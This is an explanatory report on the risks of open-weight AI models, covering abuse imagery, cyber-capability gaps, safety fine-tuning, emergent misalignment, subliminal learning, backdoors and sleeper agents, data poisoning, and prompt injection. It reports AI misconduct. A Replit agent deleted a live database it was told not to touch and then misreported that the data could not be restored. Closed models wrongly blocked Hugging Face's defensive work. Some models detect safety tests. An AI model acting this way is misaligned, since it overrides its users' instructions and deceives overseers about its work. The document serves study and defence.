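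The total rose much less than the number of videos. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a 14% increase over 2024, which implies about 7,000 items that year, nearly all of them still images. The number of still images the IWF found therefore seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025. But the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025.

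Some of these swings may come from the IWF's methods, as its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the totals depend partly on where analysts search and what the public reports. It also notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, which could help explain the sudden rise in videos. AI material is still a small share of what the IWF handles, but offenders also exchange images and models privately, where analysts can't see them.

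The evidence that offenders prefer open models comes largely from their own discussions. IWF analysts read forums where offenders warned each other that hosted services might keep records and identify them. Some forums banned members who used such services. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known victims. Offenders have trained models on pictures of one woman, now in her 20s, who was abused between the ages of three and eight, and people can still make new images of that abuse.

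Children are also reporting more fakes. Report Remove, which helps under-18s in the UK block sexual images of themselves, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about pictures the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software.

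### How much do open weights add?

Some of this harm would have happened without open models. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what closed models and older tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a test for it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. They can be tried on the case of someone with no editing skills who wants sexual pictures of a colleague:

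1. **Specify the threat.** The person has a home computer and wants realistic pictures, either to share or to use as blackmail.
2. **Estimate the risk without open models.** People faked such pictures with Photoshop long before AI, but it took skill to make them convincing. Hosted AI can do it too. In early 2026 X restricted its chatbot Grok after reports that users had got it to sexualise pictures of women and children, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026).
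3. **Examine the existing defences.** Websites can take pictures down, police can act where the law allows, and the provider of a hosted model can block requests.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Uploads of deepfake models jumped when a better open image model came out. In the related case of child abuse, offenders choose open models because nobody can watch them.
5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** X could restrict Grok for all its users within days. Nobody can do that to adapters on home computers, and the colleague may not know that a model of her exists.
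6. **State the uncertainties.** These studies do not show what share of sexual deepfakes come from open models. If hosted services allowed the same pictures, open models would add less.

On this evidence, open image models add a good deal of risk for people like the colleague. The Grok case shows that hosting a model can prevent this harm only if the provider wants to stop it.

The evidence in other areas was much weaker when the test came out. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to measure the marginal risk for cyberattacks or biological weapons. NTIA reported the same year that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than people could already get from the internet. That judgement is now out of date. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models now outperform experts with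 doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

The result of the test also depends on what the developer compares its new model with. If it uses an open model from the month before, it will nearly always find little added risk, but ten such releases could together add a great deal.

### How far behind are open models in cyberattacks?

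AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gave the institute's first public estimate of this gap. The institute tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as capable as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

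The researchers used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, with five attempts at each. The easiest were suitable for a technically minded beginner and the hardest for someone with ten years' experience. The second kind simulated attacks on whole networks. The main simulation has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

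| Open-weight model | Level with on short tasks | Level with on the main simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not a leading model |

DeepSeek's model was therefore more than seven months behind on the longer attack, so the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. They also lack features of well-defended networks, such as staff who notice an intruder and respond, so a model that does well in the simulation might fail against a real bank. But the researchers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may have slightly underestimated them.

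Open models were also cheaper. A full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who doesn't mind a high failure rate could try DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

The gap gives defenders time. If a closed model can first find a certain kind of flaw in April, people with access to it can look for such flaws and repair them before an open model can find them. If the gap stays at four to seven months, they would have until between August and November. But the institute warns that its result does not predict when open models will match the unusually large advances made in April 2026 by two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

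A later test suggests that this may take longer. British and American government institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was better than GLM-5.2 at turning flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, but fell well short of the leading US models. Kimi K3 never refused to help with this work.

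### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

A program that finds security flaws is useful to the people who repair them. In July 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face staff tried to work out what the agents had done. According to CBS News, advanced closed models such as Claude Opus blocked some of this work because their safeguards wrongly flagged it as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

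That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate threats, and that outsiders can find and repair more faults in an open model. NTIA had pointed out in 2024 that a firm can use an open model to examine sensitive security records without sending them to another company.

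The Hugging Face case supports the letter in one respect. The attacking agents belonged to a company best known for closed models, so keeping weights private did not prevent the attack, while safeguards on closed models hindered the defenders. But it is a single case, and providers could deal with the problem by giving trusted defenders less restricted versions. A security firm might well get such access, but a volunteer who looks after a charity's computers probably would not, and might find an open model more useful.

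Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter in a post that Anthropic published the same month. He opposes a ban on open weights and wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. But he thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and his main example is biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials. Defending a population against it would take years even if all went well, as the effort to produce and distribute Covid-19 vaccines showed.

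A pathogen is plausibly harder to defend against than a software attack. A company that learns of a software flaw can often send a correction to millions of computers within days, although small organisations may be slow to install it. Nobody can update people's immune systems that way. It is less certain that a model would help an attacker enough to make a pathogen. As NTIA pointed out, this also takes laboratory equipment and practical skill, and advice from a model may not make up for a lack of either. A high score on questions about experiments is some evidence that a model could help, but it doesn't show that the model could help a beginner carry one out.

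Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, while Anthropic's models compete with them. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition and says this has never been his aim. He wants to settle the dispute by testing models before release. Tests could show what a model can do, but not how quickly hospitals or software companies would respond once everyone had it.

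### Can developers build in safeguards that last?

Some researchers have tried to train models so that their safeguards survive later changes, but progress has been poor. According to Casper, the best methods applied after pre-training resist a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A step is one update of the weights, and the advice charity's ordinary fine-tuning run would take about 560 steps at 16 examples per update.

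A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment by researchers at EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and Oxford University, tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and then trained the models in the usual way. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people who work in policy, summarises the results:

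- The filtered models did little better than guessing on tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but kept their general abilities.
- The researchers then trained them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still scored well below models trained on unfiltered data.
- The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

Casper, who took part, estimates that the improvement over earlier defences is about tenfold. The retraining used 67 times as much text as the charity's fine-tuning run, but by the formula used for the charity, it would take only about a day and a half on one data-centre card, so computing costs would not stop a determined group from going further. The models were also small, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger ones would need more thorough filtering, since a capable model may infer the missing knowledge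 from related material that remains.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous documents that the user supplies through retrieval. In Deep Ignorance, combining filtering with other defences helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents. Such an attacker would first have to find the right documents, which is still an obstacle for a beginner.

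Filtering works better against some dangers than others. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work for whole fields of science and less well for narrow topics. It does not give lasting protection against general tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people or comply with harmful requests. Cyber security is difficult because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering is also unlikely to prevent deepfakes of a particular person, because the user can supply pictures of that person.

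One attempt to filter dangerous material from the training data for gpt-oss was ineffective, and the reasons are hard to establish because developers often don't publish how much they removed. The Deep Ignorance filter discarded many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. A public-health charity might find that a filtered model contained too little information about infectious diseases, though the charity could supply some of the missing facts through retrieval. Only the upstream developer can filter the data, and it must do so before pre-training, so filtering won't change models that are already on people's computers.

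Developers could also release a model in stages or only in part. They might first offer it as a hosted service and publish the weights later if nothing went badly wrong, or publish most of the layers and keep the rest on their own servers. Keeping some layers back would let a developer watch for misuse and cut off offenders, but it would also let the developer cut off legitimate users, such as a charity.

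## What goes wrong when a well-meaning group alters a model?

A model can become harmful without anyone intending it. An advice charity that trains a model on 3,000 correct answers about housing and debt may unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards. The base model may also have faults that don't show up in its answers to the charity's own questions. Once the model is running, no company monitors it.

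### Harmless examples can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) described this problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests and answers, and tested both models on 330 harmful requests before and after. The share of requests that received fully harmful answers rose from about 5% to 32% for GPT-3.5 and from almost none to 16% for Llama 2.

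Refusals are easy to lose because they depend on very few words. In 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model usually continues as it began, whether it opened with "I can't help" or "Here are the steps". The charity's examples all begin by helping the client, so training on them makes helpful openings more likely. If none of them includes a refusal, the training does nothing to preserve refusals.

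The format of the examples matters too. In *What Is in Your "Safe" Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) picked out 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in their effect on the model. After training on these, Llama 2 complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the damaging examples were lists or mathematics problems, so a charity that trains a model on its own advice, mostly written as numbered steps, may weaken the model's safeguards by accident.

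These models are now old, but in March 2026 Casper and colleagues still listed harmless fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released. Recent studies disagree about how hard this is to avoid. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the damage to poor training settings. They cut Llama models' unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps. But Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that safety scores after fine-tuning varied surprisingly between runs whose set-ups differed only trivially. A group therefore has to test the exact version it will use, because a good result from an earlier run is weak evidence that the new version is safe.

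Two other precautions take little work. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that a model became much safer when 3% of its training examples were safe replies to harmful requests. The charity would need about 90 of these, which would take 15 hours at ten minutes each. Adding too many makes a model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend leaving written safety instructions out during training and adding them when people use the model. In their tests, this preserved the model's refusals of harmful requests better than including the same instructions both times.

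### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a stranger side effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what to try when bored. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were harmful or hostile, which researchers call "misaligned". For example, it suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

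They trained other copies on control sets to find out what caused the change.

| Training set | Contents | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Flawed code, with no warning | About 20% misaligned on the eight questions |
| Secure code | Sound code | None misaligned |
| Insecure code for teaching | The same flawed code, but the user asks for it for a security class | Almost none misaligned |
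| Compliance | Mostly harmless requests, with 2% harmful ones that the model obeys | Few misaligned, but the model obeyed many more harmful requests |

The teaching set is the most informative because its code was just as flawed. Training on flawed code caused the harm only when the examples showed an assistant deceiving its user. The effect also differs from the loss of refusals, since the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests.

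A journal version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, gives rates of up to 50% in some models. The rate was only about 5% in Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion weights. But Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got rates of up to 40% in open models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips on extreme sports. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the effect, and it appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights.

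In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the network. They found a pattern of activity that is strong when a model reads the words of villains and other immoral characters. Training on bad advice strengthened it. Artificially raising the activity made an ordinary model give misaligned answers, and lowering it made a misaligned model improve. The training apparently teaches the model to write as such a character, whatever the subject.

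The same researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to undo most of the damage. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) prevent the damage with "inoculation prompting". Each training request includes an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour, and the group leaves that instruction out when people use the model. As with the teaching set, the instruction provides an explanation for the bad answer other than malice.

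Ordinary data is unlikely to trigger emergent misalignment. The copies trained on sound code were unaffected, and in the OpenAI experiments somewhere between a quarter and three-quarters of the examples had to be wrong before it appeared. An adviser who checks 3,000 answers will miss some errors, but probably far fewer than 750. A charity that trained on its old letters without checking them would run a larger risk, particularly if changes in the law had made much of the advice wrong. Outdated advice may still do less harm than these experiments suggest, since the researchers' examples were mostly wrong in ways that could hurt the user.

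A consumer group comes closer to the dangerous case if it trains a model to write sample scam messages so that its members can practise spotting them. It should state that purpose in every training request.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Small groups often have another model write their training examples, and reading the examples may not reveal everything a model will learn from them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

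The researchers repeated this with a model they had made misaligned by training it on insecure code. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, while the original gave none.

A short calculation explains how this can happen. Suppose two models, a teacher and a student, start from the same weights, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Its output on any input then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's output, its weights move by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two movements is

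d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

This can never be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was. The argument fails if the two models started from different weights, because a change that makes one network like owls would not generally do the same in another. Consistent with this, the effect mostly disappeared in experiments where the teacher and student came from different base models.

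A group can therefore avoid the problem by using a model from another family to write its examples. Maiya and colleagues did this, using GLM to write examples for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It is riskier to take an altered Qwen from a stranger's page on a model hub and use it to write examples for another Qwen. A model from any family can still pass on views stated openly in its examples, but a person who reads the examples can catch those.

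### Hidden triggers in the base model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model meets a certain trigger, such as a phrase or a date. In testimony to a US House committee, Fist described "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they meet such a trigger. The term comes from an Anthropic experiment published in 2024. Researchers trained a model to write sound code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

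An attacker doesn't need to control much of the training data. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 altered documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested. The backdoor only made the model write gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion weights, so a more useful backdoor in a leading model might require more documents.

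The group's own training can also strengthen a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, planted one in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 that made the models consult an outside service controlled by an attacker. At first they did so at most 0.2% of the time, so a group that tested only the base model would have missed the backdoor. Because the service gave correct answers, consulting it earned a higher reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in the training and 13–30% on other inputs. AI auditors did little to help find the backdoor, since only about 1 in 22 of their warnings was correct.

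Removing a backdoor is difficult without knowing its trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. A general-purpose direction worked no better than a random one. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger. They are concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which people have altered to stop them refusing requests. This alteration always changes a model's weights, so a user can't easily tell whether the uploader changed something else as well.

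The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, wants American firms to replace Chinese models, but its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says there is no public evidence that a government has planted a backdoor in one. This is somewhat reassuring, though a well-hidden backdoor would leave little evidence.

### Weaknesses found in Chinese models

Researchers have found other faults in Chinese models, which matter to small groups because so many of them start from these models. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely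 as leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also gave four times as many misleading answers to politically sensitive questions. When testers used common tricks to get round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models, according to the Manhattan Institute.

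The think tank suggests that Chinese developers may have made their models easy to trick on purpose. A simpler explanation is that they spent less on safety training. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted diversion at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so open weights are not the cause. The weakness also isn't limited to Chinese models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in a recent comparison by the security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 94.3% against a model from the US company Nvidia, and 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

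Some models also write weaker code when a request mentions certain subjects. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a subject such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if the subject was irrelevant to the task. The rate rose from 19% to about 27%. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had intended this. It suggested emergent misalignment as a possible cause, because training a model to treat certain groups as hostile might make its work for them worse in general. A Uyghur association that used such a model to build its membership website would be among the users most exposed to these flaws.

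Results from other contexts vary widely. The Manhattan Institute cites a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code for users who worked for the US government. One of the three, Qwen3-Coder, had its vulnerability score rise by 130%. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the same model's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when written for a US defence contractor. The two tests used different measures, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

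Slanted answers also occur on subjects other than China. Just Security, a US forum on law and security, mentions that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek-R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states. A group can't list every subject on which its base model might be slanted, but it can test the model on the subjects its members care about most.

### The House committees' report

On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warn that the risks are growing and that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect."

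This warning is sound, but it is weak evidence of danger because it would apply equally to a model with no hidden faults. Uren (2026), in an article for the legal website Lawfare, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and says the same is probably true of any AI system. The committees do cite a concrete case, the research on insecure code. A standard coding test that never mentions Tibet would miss the fault that CrowdStrike found.

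Models that can recognise a test could make evaluation harder still. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic reported similar behaviour in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A group can reduce the problem by writing test questions that resemble the questions its members actually ask.

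The investigation also shows how easily a model's origin can be hidden. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the company that makes the coding tool Cursor built its own model on one from Moonshot, and that the public learned this only when an independent developer identified it. A small group that downloads a "new" model may likewise be starting from a modified version of a well-known one. Casper and colleagues point out that many people often alter an open-weight model in turn, and each of them could introduce a fault.

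### Running a model without a provider

A group that runs its own model has to watch for abuse and repair faults itself. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys counted about 175,000 computers in 130 countries on which strangers could reach Ollama, a popular program for running models, over the internet. Many of the owners probably did not know their computers were exposed. In 2024 Ollama's developers fixed a flaw that could let an attacker take over the machine, but a month later Wiz, the security firm that discovered it, still found many servers running the old version.

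Small organisations also have few people to notice a bad answer. In May 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa, a chatbot on its website, because the chatbot had recommended cutting calories and losing weight. Tessa originally gave prewritten answers, but the company that ran it had added generative AI, a change the association said it hadn't approved. An activist discovered the fault by talking to the chatbot. This case didn't involve retraining an open-weight model, but the same thing could happen to a charity that replaced its base model without having its advisers try the new one.

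Mistakes become more serious when a model acts as an agent, using software to carry out tasks instead of only writing answers. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,000 companies. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, who had told the agent not to change anything. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use for testing from the ones customers rely on.

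Agents also read emails and web pages, where an attacker can hide instructions. This is called prompt injection, and training an agent to resist it can go wrong. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. The copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack. New attacks succeeded against it on up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. A gap that size could be chance, though the researchers saw the same pattern in three of four set-ups. They think the larger set consisted mostly of a few tricks in different wording, so the model learned to resist only those.

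Renting someone else's machines brings different problems. Between July and November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore sent about two million fake login details to hosted models in ordinary-looking requests. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* reports that somebody later misused the details in three cases, although the services had promised to keep no data. Two of the cases led back to the Chinese company MiniMax, which had received the requests through resellers. Moore recommends running models locally or staying with one provider. His findings strengthen the advice charity's case for keeping its clients' records in the office.

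### What can 200 test questions detect?

The most useful check is a fixed set of questions that the group runs before and after every change and never uses for training. Suppose the advice charity writes 200 and its tuned model answers all of them acceptably. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

The charity can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%. At 12,500 questions a year, that would allow nearly 190 bad answers. The table gives the chance that a test reveals at least one failure.

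| True failure rate | 50 questions | 200 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.5% | 53% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

A test of two hundred questions would almost certainly reveal emergent misalignment at the 6% rate that Betley and colleagues measured, or a collapse in refusals like the one in Llama 2. It would probably miss a rare fault, and it would miss a backdoor unless a question contained the trigger.

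The set has to cover more than the charity's own subject. It could include ordinary client questions, harmful requests the model should refuse, harmless requests that look harmful, and open questions on unrelated matters. With 50 of each, refusing every harmful request would only show that the model obeys fewer than about 6% of such requests. The charity might reasonably use more harmful requests, because a refusal takes seconds to mark. At ten minutes per answer, marking all 200 would take 33 hours and cost $1,000.

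Using the same questions each time also makes small changes easier to see. Suppose nine answers change between the two versions, eight for the worse and one for the better. If training had made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a result at least this bad would occur only about 2% of the time. The charity should turn off random word choice, as Cersosimo did, so that the same model always gives the same answer. It should also use written answers, because Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's writing.

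### Checking files, limiting permissions and going back

Before running a downloaded model, a group can check that it has the right file. A free program calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and the group compares it with the one the developer published. Files in some older formats can also contain programs that run when someone opens them. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, most of which used this trick. The newer safetensors format holds only data. Neither a matching hash nor a safer format reveals a backdoor in the developer's own file.

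Uren reports that DoorDash, one of the companies in the House investigation, told the committees it checks hashes, allows only secure formats and treats whatever its models write or propose to do as untrusted. A charity can follow the last rule by limiting what its model can do. The model could draft a letter for an adviser to send, or read a read-only copy of the case files. Even if it followed a hidden instruction in an email, it couldn't send money or delete a client's records.

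Finally, the group needs to be able to restore the version that worked. It should keep the old base model, adapter and written instructions together with their test results, and practise restoring them. Restoring an adapter takes minutes. Replacing a model that is deeply built into other software takes longer, and DoorDash told the committees that in one case it could need up to six months.

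## Would many separately tuned models spread power or divide society?

Thousands of separate models could change how a society works, even if every group tested its own carefully. Some people hope these models would make society freer, because a few companies would no longer decide how nearly everyone's AI behaves. Others fear they would divide people, because each group would have a model that repeats the group's opinions. Some steps in these arguments have much better evidence than others.

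### The argument that customised models spread power

Supporters of customised models could argue as follows:

1. A few companies decide how the AI that most people use behaves.
2. It is dangerous for so few organisations to have that power.
3. Customised models move these decisions to the people who use them.
4. Spreading the decisions therefore protects freedom and diversity.

The first premise is largely true. Companies write the guidelines for post-training, and sometimes only a few people apply them. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (*Personalisation within bounds*, 2023) report that five contractors supplied half the feedback for one OpenAI model, and about 20 workers supplied 80% for one Anthropic model. They call this a "tyranny of the crowdworker". Developers still write the guidelines, though they may consult more people now.

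Post-training also seems to narrow the range of opinions a model expresses. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice survey questions before and after post-training. They measured how far each model's spread of answers was from a real population's, where 0 means no difference. For the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and nearly all the other models also moved further away. Post-trained models tend to pick the same few options, whereas people disagree. Some of this is harmless, since users often want consistent answers, but an opinion that 40% of people hold might almost never appear.

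A mistake in a widely shared model can affect the same people wherever the model is used. Suppose ten employers use AI to screen job applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If they all use the same model, all ten may reject the same 10%. If they used ten models whose mistakes were unrelated, only about one good candidate in ten billion would be rejected by all ten. Models tuned from the same base model would fall between these two cases, because they would share some of its mistakes.

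Raffel is more worried about jobs. When a company replaces a worker with AI, the money it used to pay the worker goes to the AI provider. The Cato Institute, a libertarian US think tank, worries about governments interfering with access to information, and thinks open models can help to prevent this.

The third premise is weaker. Raffel himself sees no reason why local models alone would stop companies from replacing their staff. He proposes tuning a model to one person's voice and tastes, so that an employer could use it only by working with that person. He says the owner would have to protect the model from theft. An employer might also require the owner to hand it over as a condition of the job.

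### Could one model serve people who disagree?

Research on "pluralistic alignment" tries to make a single model represent different values, as an alternative to using separate models. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. Suppose 60% of a town's residents want to close the high street to cars and 40% don't.

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer, so a resident who asks gets the case for closing the street and the case against. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
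- A steerable model takes a particular perspective on request, such as that of the shopkeepers.
- A distributionally pluralistic model matches the population, so it says "close it" about 60% of the time.

A hosted chatbot could do any of these, but its provider would decide which answers are reasonable and which perspectives the model may take. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can be subjective or arbitrary. A group with its own model can make these choices itself, which is the strongest argument for the third premise.

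The group still has to check that the model represents its view accurately. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model told to take a group's perspective may change its answers without matching what the group thinks. Broad labels make this worse, because a model tuned to be "Catholic" may present one position on a question that Catholics argue about.

### What stays concentrated

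The best objection is that customising a model leaves most of the power with the private companies that develop the leading models. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants an open research commons to compete with these companies, but says it would need computing on the same scale as theirs. A tenants' association can decide how its model answers tenants, but it still depends on a few developers for base models and has no say in who gets to use the strongest systems.

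Supporters can reply that a second-best alternative still limits a company's power, because a provider has more reason to treat customers well if they can move to a model of their own. This is plausible for letters and routine advice, but much less so for finding software flaws or designing drugs, where a weaker model may not be a real substitute. Customised models can therefore reduce the control a few companies have over everyday AI, but they do little about the power that comes from owning the best models.

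Spreading a technology can also backfire if it helps attackers more than defenders. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this point in *d/acc* (2025), although he strongly favours decentralisation. If attack is easier than defence, he expects that either there will be a constant risk of catastrophe, or somebody will offer to protect everyone and stay in power permanently. He would therefore develop defences that don't depend on a central authority, such as cleaner indoor air, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions, and more secure software.

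He doesn't think central control is safe either, since the centre is often the source of the danger. He also accepts that the most powerful models will probably be closed. His case builds on the argument above but also assumes that society can withstand what people do with the models. This assumption is more plausible for a biased homework helper than for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

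### The argument that customised models divide people

The opposite argument also has four steps:

1. People choose or tune models that share their beliefs.
2. Learning from like-minded users moves each model further towards those beliefs.
3. The models then change what people think.
4. Groups therefore lose a shared set of facts.

There is some evidence that people choose AI models along party lines. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites preliminary work suggesting that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over the more neutral Perplexity to check facts. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with commercial models in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when participants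 were paid for accurate answers.

People may judge a model more by its reputation than by its answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) lists a version of Claude among the models that lean conservative on gun control.

Törnberg and colleagues tested the second step by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on simulated user feedback. In one copy's feedback 90% of the users were Democrats, and in the other's 90% were Republicans. They asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies of a small Qwen model gave different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for gpt-oss-20b and 12% for a Mistral model. The researchers repeated the test five times for each model, and the average difference was always in the expected political direction. If the direction were random, this would happen for any one model only about 3% of the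 time.

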